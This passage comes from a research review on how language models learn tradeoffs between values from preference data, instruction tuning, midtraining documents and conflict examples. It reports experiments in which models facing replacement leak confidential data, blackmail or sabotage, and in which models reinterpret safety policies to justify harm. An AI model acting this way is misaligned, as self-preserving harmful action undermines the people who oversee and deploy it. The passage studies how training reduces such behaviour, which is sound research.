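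To rule out differences in preference data, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to counteract it. In an exploratory test, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others.

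A gap also remained between public Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence that large datasets fail to remove the original models' biases, because the developers used an extra penalty that preserves the original model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases too.

These results show that starting weights matter in practice, although in the linear theory of gradient descent they make no difference in the limit. They do not show how a reward model trades helpfulness against harmlessness, because the test used one-word answers and the datasets had not passed an agreement filter. The preference data still had some influence, since during training the Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". Data with no conflict pairs would probably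 correct an inherited tradeoff more slowly, if at all. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed value tradeoffs in language models through RLHF and also found that gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without closing.

### Instruction tuning and preference optimisation

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much this stage and preference training each change a model's values.

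The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. In a manual check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. Their main measure, drift, is the change in the average probability of a stance over a stage of training, so a drift of 0.10 means that probability rose by ten percentage points.

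They began with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral answers by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed that model's neutral answers but raised its supportive ones by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances most common in each dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

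The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and sets a target margin between the preferred and rejected responses. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than the effect of Alpaca on immigration. Their conclusion that preference training caused little or no drift is therefore somewhat too strong.

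Bhatia and colleagues suggest that preference training changed so little because winners and losers in these datasets usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supporting answer always won, and in the other it always lost. The table compares the drift in support for immigration with ordinary data and with the version in which support won:

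| Method | UltraFeedback | Synthetic pairs, support wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| SimPO | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The explanation fits DPO very well, since models trained with it drifted very little on ordinary pairs but a lot on high-contrast ones. It does not fit the other methods, which produced no more drift on high-contrast pairs than on ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the starting models may have had different instruction tuning. For PPO, Bhatia and colleagues point to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. For SimPO, they point to the margin, because training has little further effect once the preferred response leads by that much.

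Even DPO did not fully undo the effects of the earlier training stages. When the preference pairs always favoured the opposing answer, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which instruction tuning had made unlikely. A developer who adds a few conflict pairs to correct a tradeoff may also see only a partial shift if the pairs favour a response the model rarely gives.

Agreement-filtered data has even less contrast on tradeoffs than UltraFeedback. It can still have plenty of contrast on each value separately, as when one response is helpful and safe and the other is useless and dangerous. Training on such pairs could therefore change a model's values a good deal without giving it any example of how to balance them.

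There is evidence that preference training on ordinary data can also change a model's values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through training and found that safety-related values rose during instruction tuning and fell during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741, by comparing how the preferred and rejected responses activate the model. The preference pairs must therefore have contained a fairly strong signal about values, whether or not anyone intended it.

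Results from Google's Gemini are closer to those of Bhatia and colleagues. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and instruction tuning together rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They warned against assuming the same of other model families. In a follow-up, the team found that removing undesirable examples from the instruction-tuning data is often a surprisingly poor way to remove the traits they studied, which included blackmail in a contrived test. An agreement filter has a different purpose, but the result suggests that deleting examples of a behaviour may not eliminate it.

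### How training on one value changes others

A model that learns one value from preference data may also change how it prioritizes values the data never mentioned. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 66 values drawn from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and preferring reversible actions.

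The researchers trained a separate copy of a model for each of 66 values and repeated this with four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 synthetic conversations per value. For the 49 values with enough public preference data, they also trained models with DPO on 4,000 pairs per value. They then tested every model on scenarios from a pool of 11,188 in which two values favored different actions. In one scenario, a user in Charlotte with a frost warning wants a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses today, but the published advice conflicts.

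Let $a$ be how closely the model follows a value in these conflicts before training, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the same measure afterwards. The effect of the training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

which is the share of the possible increase or decrease that actually occurred. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives $G = 0.5$, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives $G = -0.5$.

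Training moved models towards the intended value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method, but it also moved other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the intended value shifted by an average of 0.33, and the others shifted by an average of 0.18 in either direction. The worst side effect was −0.79, which means that training on one value nearly eliminated another from the model's choices. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) found that training on various beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic.

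The pattern of side effects was similar across models trained the same way. The correlation was 0.89 to 0.93 between any two models trained with DPO, and 0.87 to 0.94 between any two trained on synthetic conversations. It was only 0.58 to 0.69 between a DPO model and a conversation-trained one, though this could be due to the different data as much as to the method. The similarity across model families is consistent with the "Love" and "Freedom" results, because base models can start with different priorities even if the same values rise and fall together in each.

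Predicting these effects before training is harder. One method assumes that training on one value will raise another if their written descriptions are similar, but its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. The best methods instead compared the model's internal activations. For each value, Liu and colleagues generated responses that followed it and responses that opposed it, then represented the value as the average difference in activations between the two sets. The similarity between two values' representations predicted the side effects with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effect of value A on value B can differ from the effect of B on A.

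A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so a developer could use it to choose which side effects to test for, but would still need to run the tests. The representations were also moderately useful for predicting robustness. The researchers trained Qwen models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated one of those values into the conversation and had the user ask for more. Models trained on sets with more similar representations tended to be better at returning to their values ($\rho = 0.43$).

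Because every test scenario involved a conflict, this is some of the most direct evidence that training on one value affects tradeoffs between others. But the training data was not limited to cases where the values agreed. The researchers selected preference pairs for a clear difference on one value, without checking whether the preferred answer was worse on others. For the synthetic conversations, they told the model writing the answers to put the chosen value above everything else. A similar study using only pairs where the preferred answer is no worse on any value would show whether the side effects are as large.

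### Written reasons for ambiguous examples

So far, the missing tradeoff has come from whatever the model learned earlier. A developer could instead state it in words. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version of this with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. People and models saw two labelled sentences that didn't show which feature determined the label. Without a useful instruction, most were right about half the time. With an instruction that named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one of six tasks, and the best model of the time came close. Up to twenty labelled examples could also show which feature mattered, provided the two features did not always occur together.

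Those instructions were in the prompt, but text from earlier training can also have a lasting effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining on documents that called AI systems aligned or misaligned made models behave accordingly. The effect persisted through later training. The paper also raises the concern that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could wash out values learned from documents.

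Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents to control which of two values a model learns from the same examples. A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Their method has three steps:

1. start with a pretrained model and write a spec that gives reasons for the desired behaviour;
2. train the model on a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec;
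3. fine-tune it on conversations that show the behaviour.

In the main demonstration, the conversations expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is associated with America, or just for its taste. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. For each spec, they trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

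The model trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds. As a control, they trained models on the documents and general instructions but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly, so the documents alone do not explain the whole effect.

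The cheese preferences are much like agreement pairs, because they fit either value or any mixture of the two. The experiment is good evidence that written reasons can determine which value a model learns from such examples. But each model read documents about only one of the values, and the tests measured how far its behaviour followed that value in new areas. No test made a model that had learned both values choose between a cheap import and an expensive American product, so the experiment does not show that documents can set how much of one value a model will give up for the other.

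### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In this test, a model works as an email agent for a company, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why harmful means are unreliable even for good ends, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning consisted of simple one-turn conversations, with no email or tools. The figures are percentages of misaligned behaviour:

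| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The large drop held across four seeds. For Qwen3, though, fine-tuning with reasoning had already removed most of the misbehaviour, and with enough examples it matched the combined method at close to zero. In that case the documents mainly reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. The combined method needed about a tenth as many examples with reasoning on Qwen3, and about a fortieth as many on Qwen2.5. These comparisons used a single seed.

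Unlike the cheese test, this one contains a real conflict, because the model must accept its own replacement to behave well. But the spec addressed that conflict directly, so the result shows only that a model can apply a written priority in an unfamiliar setting, not how it would resolve a conflict the spec never mentioned.

In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the cheese experiment started from base models, while the email tests started from instruction-tuned models. A commenter worries that a model that already has a concept of itself might treat the documents as a role to play. The email results don't rule this out, since a model playing a role could also pass the test.

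### Bare rules, explanations and subrules

A spec can state a priority as a rule or explain the reasons for it. To compare the two, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and reasons behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was about as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each spec.

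Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour compared with the bare rules. They also reduced a failure in which the model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. The figures are percentages of that failure:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with explanations | 2 | 0 |

The subrules helped, as supporters of detailed rules would expect, since more coverage should leave fewer gaps. The argument for explanations is that a model can apply a reason in situations nobody listed. The results support using explanations to counter this particular failure, most clearly for Qwen2.5. However, they come from one family of tests, and all five rules concerned a problem the researchers had in mind when they wrote them. Dilemmas often involve two reasonable rules, and explaining each one separately may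 not show which matters more.

### Midtraining Gemini

A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, in June 2026. They wrote a list of positive traits, trained the model on documents describing a world in which Gemini has these traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that show them. They did not repeat the cheese experiment, so their work replicates the general approach but not the control over competing values.

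The team used four tests unlike the fine-tuning data. In the first, the model acted as a therapist to a client with escalating delusions. In the second, it had strong incentives to break constraints to reach a goal. The third was a version of the company email test, and in the fourth, a second model tried to provoke violations of the traits in a series of five-turn conversations. Fine-tuning improved the results on all four. The documents improved them on most and often added to the effect of fine-tuning, with little loss of general ability. But the team worked for many weeks before getting positive results from the documents, and their early models could name the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. A model that can recite a priority may therefore fail to follow it in a dilemma.

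Some of the team's failures came from examples that were individually reasonable. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they generated many conversations in which it did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team thinks that a model trained on a dataset full of cases where a trait applies learns to show the trait everywhere. Agreement-only data could have a similar effect, because it contains no case where one value should take priority over another.

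The document that worked best for Gemini also explained how to trade traits off and when not to follow them. The team did not test these explanations separately, so they may not be why the document worked. A direct test could build on the cheese experiment. Researchers would train models on the same cheese conversations, along with documents about both affordability and American products. One version of the documents would put affordability first, another would put American products first, and a third would leave the order open. Each model would then be offered cheap imports and expensive American goods. If the models followed the stated order across seeds, written principles could teach a tradeoff that the conversations leave out. If they did not, the developer would still need examples of the conflict itself.

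## How many conflict cases it takes

A developer who dislikes how a model settles dilemmas can add labelled conflict pairs to its training data. These pairs are one kind of disambiguating example, which is a training example on which two candidate rules give different answers. In the mixing experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, the balance shifted steeply when the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 10% to 20%. Most other evidence comes from experiments that varied the share of disambiguating examples in video games, grammar exercises and an invented shipping office.

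### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent ignored the coin once it was no longer at the right-hand end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent could still get past enemies and obstacles, but its goal was "go right" instead of "get the coin".

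They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. One such level is enough in principle to distinguish the two goals, because an agent that misses the coin scores nothing there, but training needs enough of these levels that pursuing the wrong goal significantly lowers the agent's total reward.

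Variety alone may not be enough. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner soon led it to the cheese anyway.

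*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives another example in which the training data did contain the answer. An agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after destroying the monsters, although it had never earned a point for a shield. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

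### When the wrong goal costs too little

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why a few disambiguating cases can be too few. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, such as "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its score on each goal runs from 0 to 1. They define two kinds of level:

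- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than $C$.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in later use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best average score it may stop. Theorem 1 states that if

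$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

then some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best training score, yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later use and loses more than $\beta C$ on the true goal.

A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 2% of training levels are distinguishing, that loss is at most 0.02, so the policy counts as near-optimal when training stops within 0.05 of the best score. If 90% of levels in later use are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.45 on average.

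Theorem 1 shows that training may end at the wrong policy, but whether it does also depends on the learner's inductive bias. A share of distinguishing levels above $\varepsilon$ is not always enough to rule that policy out. A policy that loses 0.5 on each distinguishing level has an average loss of $0.5\alpha$, which exceeds 0.05 only when $\alpha$ is above 10%. When the loss per mistake is smaller, training needs more distinguishing levels to rule the policy out.

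Close tradeoffs in preference data pose a similar problem. If labellers split 52 to 48 on a conflict pair, a model that predicts 48 to 52 fits their labels almost as well as one that predicts the true split. A developer would need many such pairs to correct how the model trades one value against the other.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid mazes, with shares of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, needed roughly these shares to teach the true goal:

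| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |

The mouse may have unlearned the dish more easily because it had to search for the dish, as it did for the cheese, whereas the corner never moved. Training for much longer made the mouse slightly more robust in the dish maze.

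### Choosing levels by regret

A developer with few distinguishing cases can make training use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected score on the true goal. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it.

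Theorem 2 states that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on the true goal, whatever mix of levels it meets later. The optimal policy can observe which level it is in, so its regret is zero on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare.

Practical methods approximate this with a program that chooses the training levels. The program:

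1. samples new levels from the original mix and estimates the agent's regret on each;
2. keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of fixed size;
3. trains the agent on levels from the store and updates the estimates.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 level out of 1,000, and the mouse always runs to the corner. Its regret is close to zero on the other 999. If the program samples 10,000 levels and keeps the 100 with the highest regret, it will keep the ten or so where the cheese is away from the corner, raising their share from 0.1% to about 10%. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese, its regret on those levels falls and the program is less likely to keep them.

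In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method taught the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. The best method also made small random edits to stored levels, so it could produce many variants of a useful one. When the researchers gave this method exact regrets, computed by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, it was robust in all three mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

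Exact regrets are rarely available. A more realistic estimate is the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average there. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom reached a high score by luck, and the estimated regret was too low.

The regret methods usually need at least a few distinguishing levels in the original mix, because otherwise the program has nothing to amplify. They could succeed with none if the program's edits can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

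They also need a correct reward on those levels. In a maze this is simple, since the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, wherever it is. For a language model, someone has to decide how good each response to a dilemma is. A reward model trained only on agreement pairs cannot do this reliably, because those pairs don't determine its exchange rate. Choosing prompts by regret computed with that reward model would train the language model to follow an arbitrary tradeoff more closely. Regret could help a developer get more out of a small set of conflict labels, but the developer would still need those labels.

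### Grammar tasks and pretraining

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how pretraining changes the number of disambiguating examples a language model needs. In its dataset, MSGS, a model sorts sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. A model could therefore learn either a grammatical rule about the verb or a surface rule about "the". MSGS pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, making 20 tasks.

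The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that followed the grammatical rule and broke the surface rule. With about 10,000 training sentences per task, this meant 10, 30 or 100 examples. They tested twelve RoBERTa models that they had pretrained themselves and the public version:

| Words of pretraining text | Share at which the grammatical rule began to win |
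|---|---|
| 1 million | Shift incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (public version) | Partly winning at 0% |

Most of the models could learn the grammatical rules when no surface rule fit the data, so the models with less pretraining often could use grammar but relied on the easier cue instead. The models rarely relied on sentence length but relied heavily on capital letters. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and title case, models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 disambiguating sentences, while the public RoBERTa needed 10.

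Current models are trained on far more text than RoBERTa was, so they may need even fewer examples to learn a rule that pretraining favours. Grammar is such a rule, because it helps a model predict text. There is no similar reason to expect pretraining to favour the tradeoff a developer wants between honesty and kindness. If pretraining favours a different tradeoff, as the "Love" and "Freedom" results suggest it can, more pretraining might increase the number of conflict pairs needed.

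### Training on difficult examples alone

A developer might go to the other extreme and train only on difficult cases. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tried something like this with WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense. They trained a RoBERTa model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer after each pass. They called a question ambiguous if this confidence fluctuated a lot, and easy if it was high and steady.

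A new model trained on the most ambiguous third of the questions scored 87.6% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. But a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance, even after several restarts. A random 17% was enough for a model to learn, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the ambiguous questions with easy ones, the model learned and did better on WinoGrande than one trained on a random sample of the same size. Replacing too many made the results worse again.

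Here, "ambiguous" describes an example on which the model's confidence changes, whereas in the grammar experiments it described a question whose answer fits two rules. A lopsided conflict pair could therefore be easy by this measure, and an agreement pair with two similar responses could be ambiguous. The experiment is a reason to keep some easy examples when training on hard ones, but it does not show what share of a preference dataset should be conflict pairs.

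### Conflict cases in language models

Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, may have had too few conflict cases. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps most of its training questions were harmless, so "give an informative answer" fit the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so the labellers may have preferred such answers, and Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

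The clearest recent measurement comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model can choose the cheapest crew, which they call the Coin rule, or follow a Charter, a set of fairness rules that never mention cost. Before giving each model this task, they trained it on synthetic documents that described dispatchers following one of the two.

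The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples. In one version, the Coin and Charter rules always picked the same crew, so the examples resembled agreement pairs. In another, the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the rules disagreed and the answer went against the documents. They tested the models on new cases of disagreement. With a model of about 110 billion parameters and 190 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the results were:

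| Documents describe | Follows them after agreeing examples only (%) | Follows them after 2% opposing examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 |
| Coin | 92 | 46 |

The 164 examples had more influence than the documents. The pattern also held for Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, although the researchers ran most conditions only once. The Charter model changed more than the Coin model, possibly because "choose the cheapest" is a simpler rule than a list of qualifications and tie-breakers.

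These few examples also changed how the model weighed price against the Charter. After training on agreeing examples alone, the Charter model kept choosing the Charter's crew even as the researchers raised that crew's price. With the 2% of opposing examples included, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. Both versions discussed and endorsed the Charter at about the same rate in ordinary conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its priorities would have missed the change.

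In a third version, 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured Coin, and the rest fit both. This removed most of the documents' effect, whichever rule they described. Conflict cases with inconsistent answers can therefore weaken a priority without replacing it with a clear alternative.

This matters for agreement filters, which let some conflict pairs through when labels are wrong. At the 15% error rate per label used earlier, if 40% of all pairs are true conflicts, about 19% of the pairs that pass the filter will be conflict pairs with one wrong label. A wrong harmlessness label makes the more helpful response look better on both objectives, and a wrong helpfulness label makes the more harmless response look better on both. With equal error rates, the two effects balance. If labellers instead get 20% of harmlessness labels and 10% of helpfulness labels wrong, 69% of the conflict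 pairs that pass will favour the more helpful response. The model's tradeoff could then depend on which objective is harder to label. This is an inference, since Baines and colleagues trained on example answers, not preference pairs.

When there are no conflict cases, the training method can also matter. With a newer Gemma model, the Charter documents increased Charter choices by 34% after supervised training on agreeing examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After this reinforcement learning, models mostly chose the cheaper crew, whichever documents they had been given.

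*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training data with different amounts of misleading correlation, using Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, models trained with DPO averaged 40.1% accuracy with a correlation of 10% and 37.1% with a correlation of 90%. On another, they averaged 11.9% and 13.3%. These differences are small and point in opposite directions, so they do not suggest a threshold.

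### Forming candidate rules without conflict labels

A developer may have many dilemmas but no labels for them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio of a wrong rule as the share of cases on which it agrees with the right one. With clean agreement pairs, this ratio is 1 for every wrong exchange rate. Diversification methods address this by learning several rules that fit the training data and then choosing among them. For example, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains a small set of different classifiers on data in which a misleading cue predicts every label, then uses a little extra data to select one.

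In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the moved coin using ACE, a proprietary algorithm. They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards, moving mostly right and saving images of what it saw. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

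The researchers used the candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the correct one. They tested both on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple policy of moving right | 55.50 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42 |
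| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70 |

The simple policy often reaches the coin by accident, so the first row is the right baseline. The prudent agent beat that baseline by about 10 points without any labels for the new levels, and the single human choice added about 6 more points.

Averaging works in CoinRun because the agent can usually collect the coin and then go right. In a dilemma, it has to give something up. Averaging a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward would weight them equally, in whatever units they use. A human's choice between them would be more useful, but that choice is itself a label that settles a conflict.

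ACE also had to find the right candidate. Langosco and colleagues note that their agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right, though further tests favoured the simpler explanation. A set of only two candidates could easily have left out the coin. For value tradeoffs, the candidates include every possible exchange rate as well as thresholds and absolute priorities, so choosing between two of them would leave most of the question open.

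### Why the thresholds differ

The shares that changed a model's behaviour range from 0.1% to 10%:

| Study | Task | Share of disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | Sorting sentences | 0.1% to 1%, or 10 to 100 examples |
| Baines and colleagues | Assigning crews | 2%, or 164 examples |
| Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun | 2% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Grid mazes | About 1% or 10% |

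These figures do not all measure the same thing. The grammar figures mark where one rule begins to overtake another, while the maze figures mark where ordinary training becomes reliable. In the crew experiment, 2% was enough to change the outcome, but a smaller share might also have been enough.

Part of the variation comes from how strongly the learner is biased toward the wrong rule, which is why RoBERTa needed fewer examples as its pretraining increased. It also depends on how heavily the wrong rule is penalized. A sentence classifier gets a clear penalty for each wrong label, whereas a mouse that goes to the wrong place first may still find the cheese later. Classifiers and language models can also train on the same few examples repeatedly, but an agent in a maze has to discover by trial and error that a different action would have earned more reward.

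A percentage also doesn't show the number of examples. One percent is 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. The count matters more if the model mainly needs to see enough separate cases, while the share matters more if the conflict cases have to outweigh a rule that works everywhere else. Researchers would have to vary dataset size and the number of conflict cases separately to find out which matters more.

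### From one dilemma to the next

In most of these experiments, every disambiguating example supports the same rule, and the labels are correct by design. An agent that learns to follow the coin in one level, for example, can apply that rule in all the others. With tradeoffs between values, a rule that works in one case may not work in others, and the labels may be wrong.

A developer could find a single exchange rate with few labels. Suppose the right weight on helpfulness is some number between 0 and 1, the labels contain no mistakes, and the developer can choose each conflict pair freely. Each label can halve the range of possible weights, so seven labels narrow it to less than 0.01. If the right weight differs between 50 kinds of situation, and the answer for one kind gives no information about the others, the developer needs 350 labels. Labelling mistakes or a learner strongly biased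 toward the wrong weight would increase the number.

Real dilemmas probably fall between these cases. A label showing that a model should tell a nurse the lethal dose of a painkiller gives some guidance about a similar question from a pharmacist, but very little about whether to tell a worried parent what a teenager said in confidence. Shah and colleagues raise the same difficulty for training in general, since developers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deploying a model.

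Baines and colleagues found that training on thousands of conflict cases for some rules carried over only partly to others. The documents the models read included all seven of the Charter's rules for choosing a crew. The researchers then trained the models on examples in which the Charter and Coin rules always disagreed and the Charter always won, but only five of the seven rules ever decided the answer. The models learned those five fully. On the other two, which they had read about but not practised, the largest model followed the Charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

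Results from Anthropic are more encouraging. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in tests where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotage. They compared several sets of training conversations:

| Training conversations | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Dilemmas like the test, with correct actions | 30 million | 15 |
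| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning added | About 30 million | About 3 |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

The advice conversations were much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles in its constitution, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, close to the starting rate.

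In these tests, training on thousands of dilemmas paired with only the correct action barely helped, while a much smaller set that explained how to weigh the considerations generalized to situations the model had not been trained on. The tests had a clearly wrong option, so they do not show how many examples a model needs to learn a close tradeoff between two legitimate values.

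## How language models behave on value dilemmas

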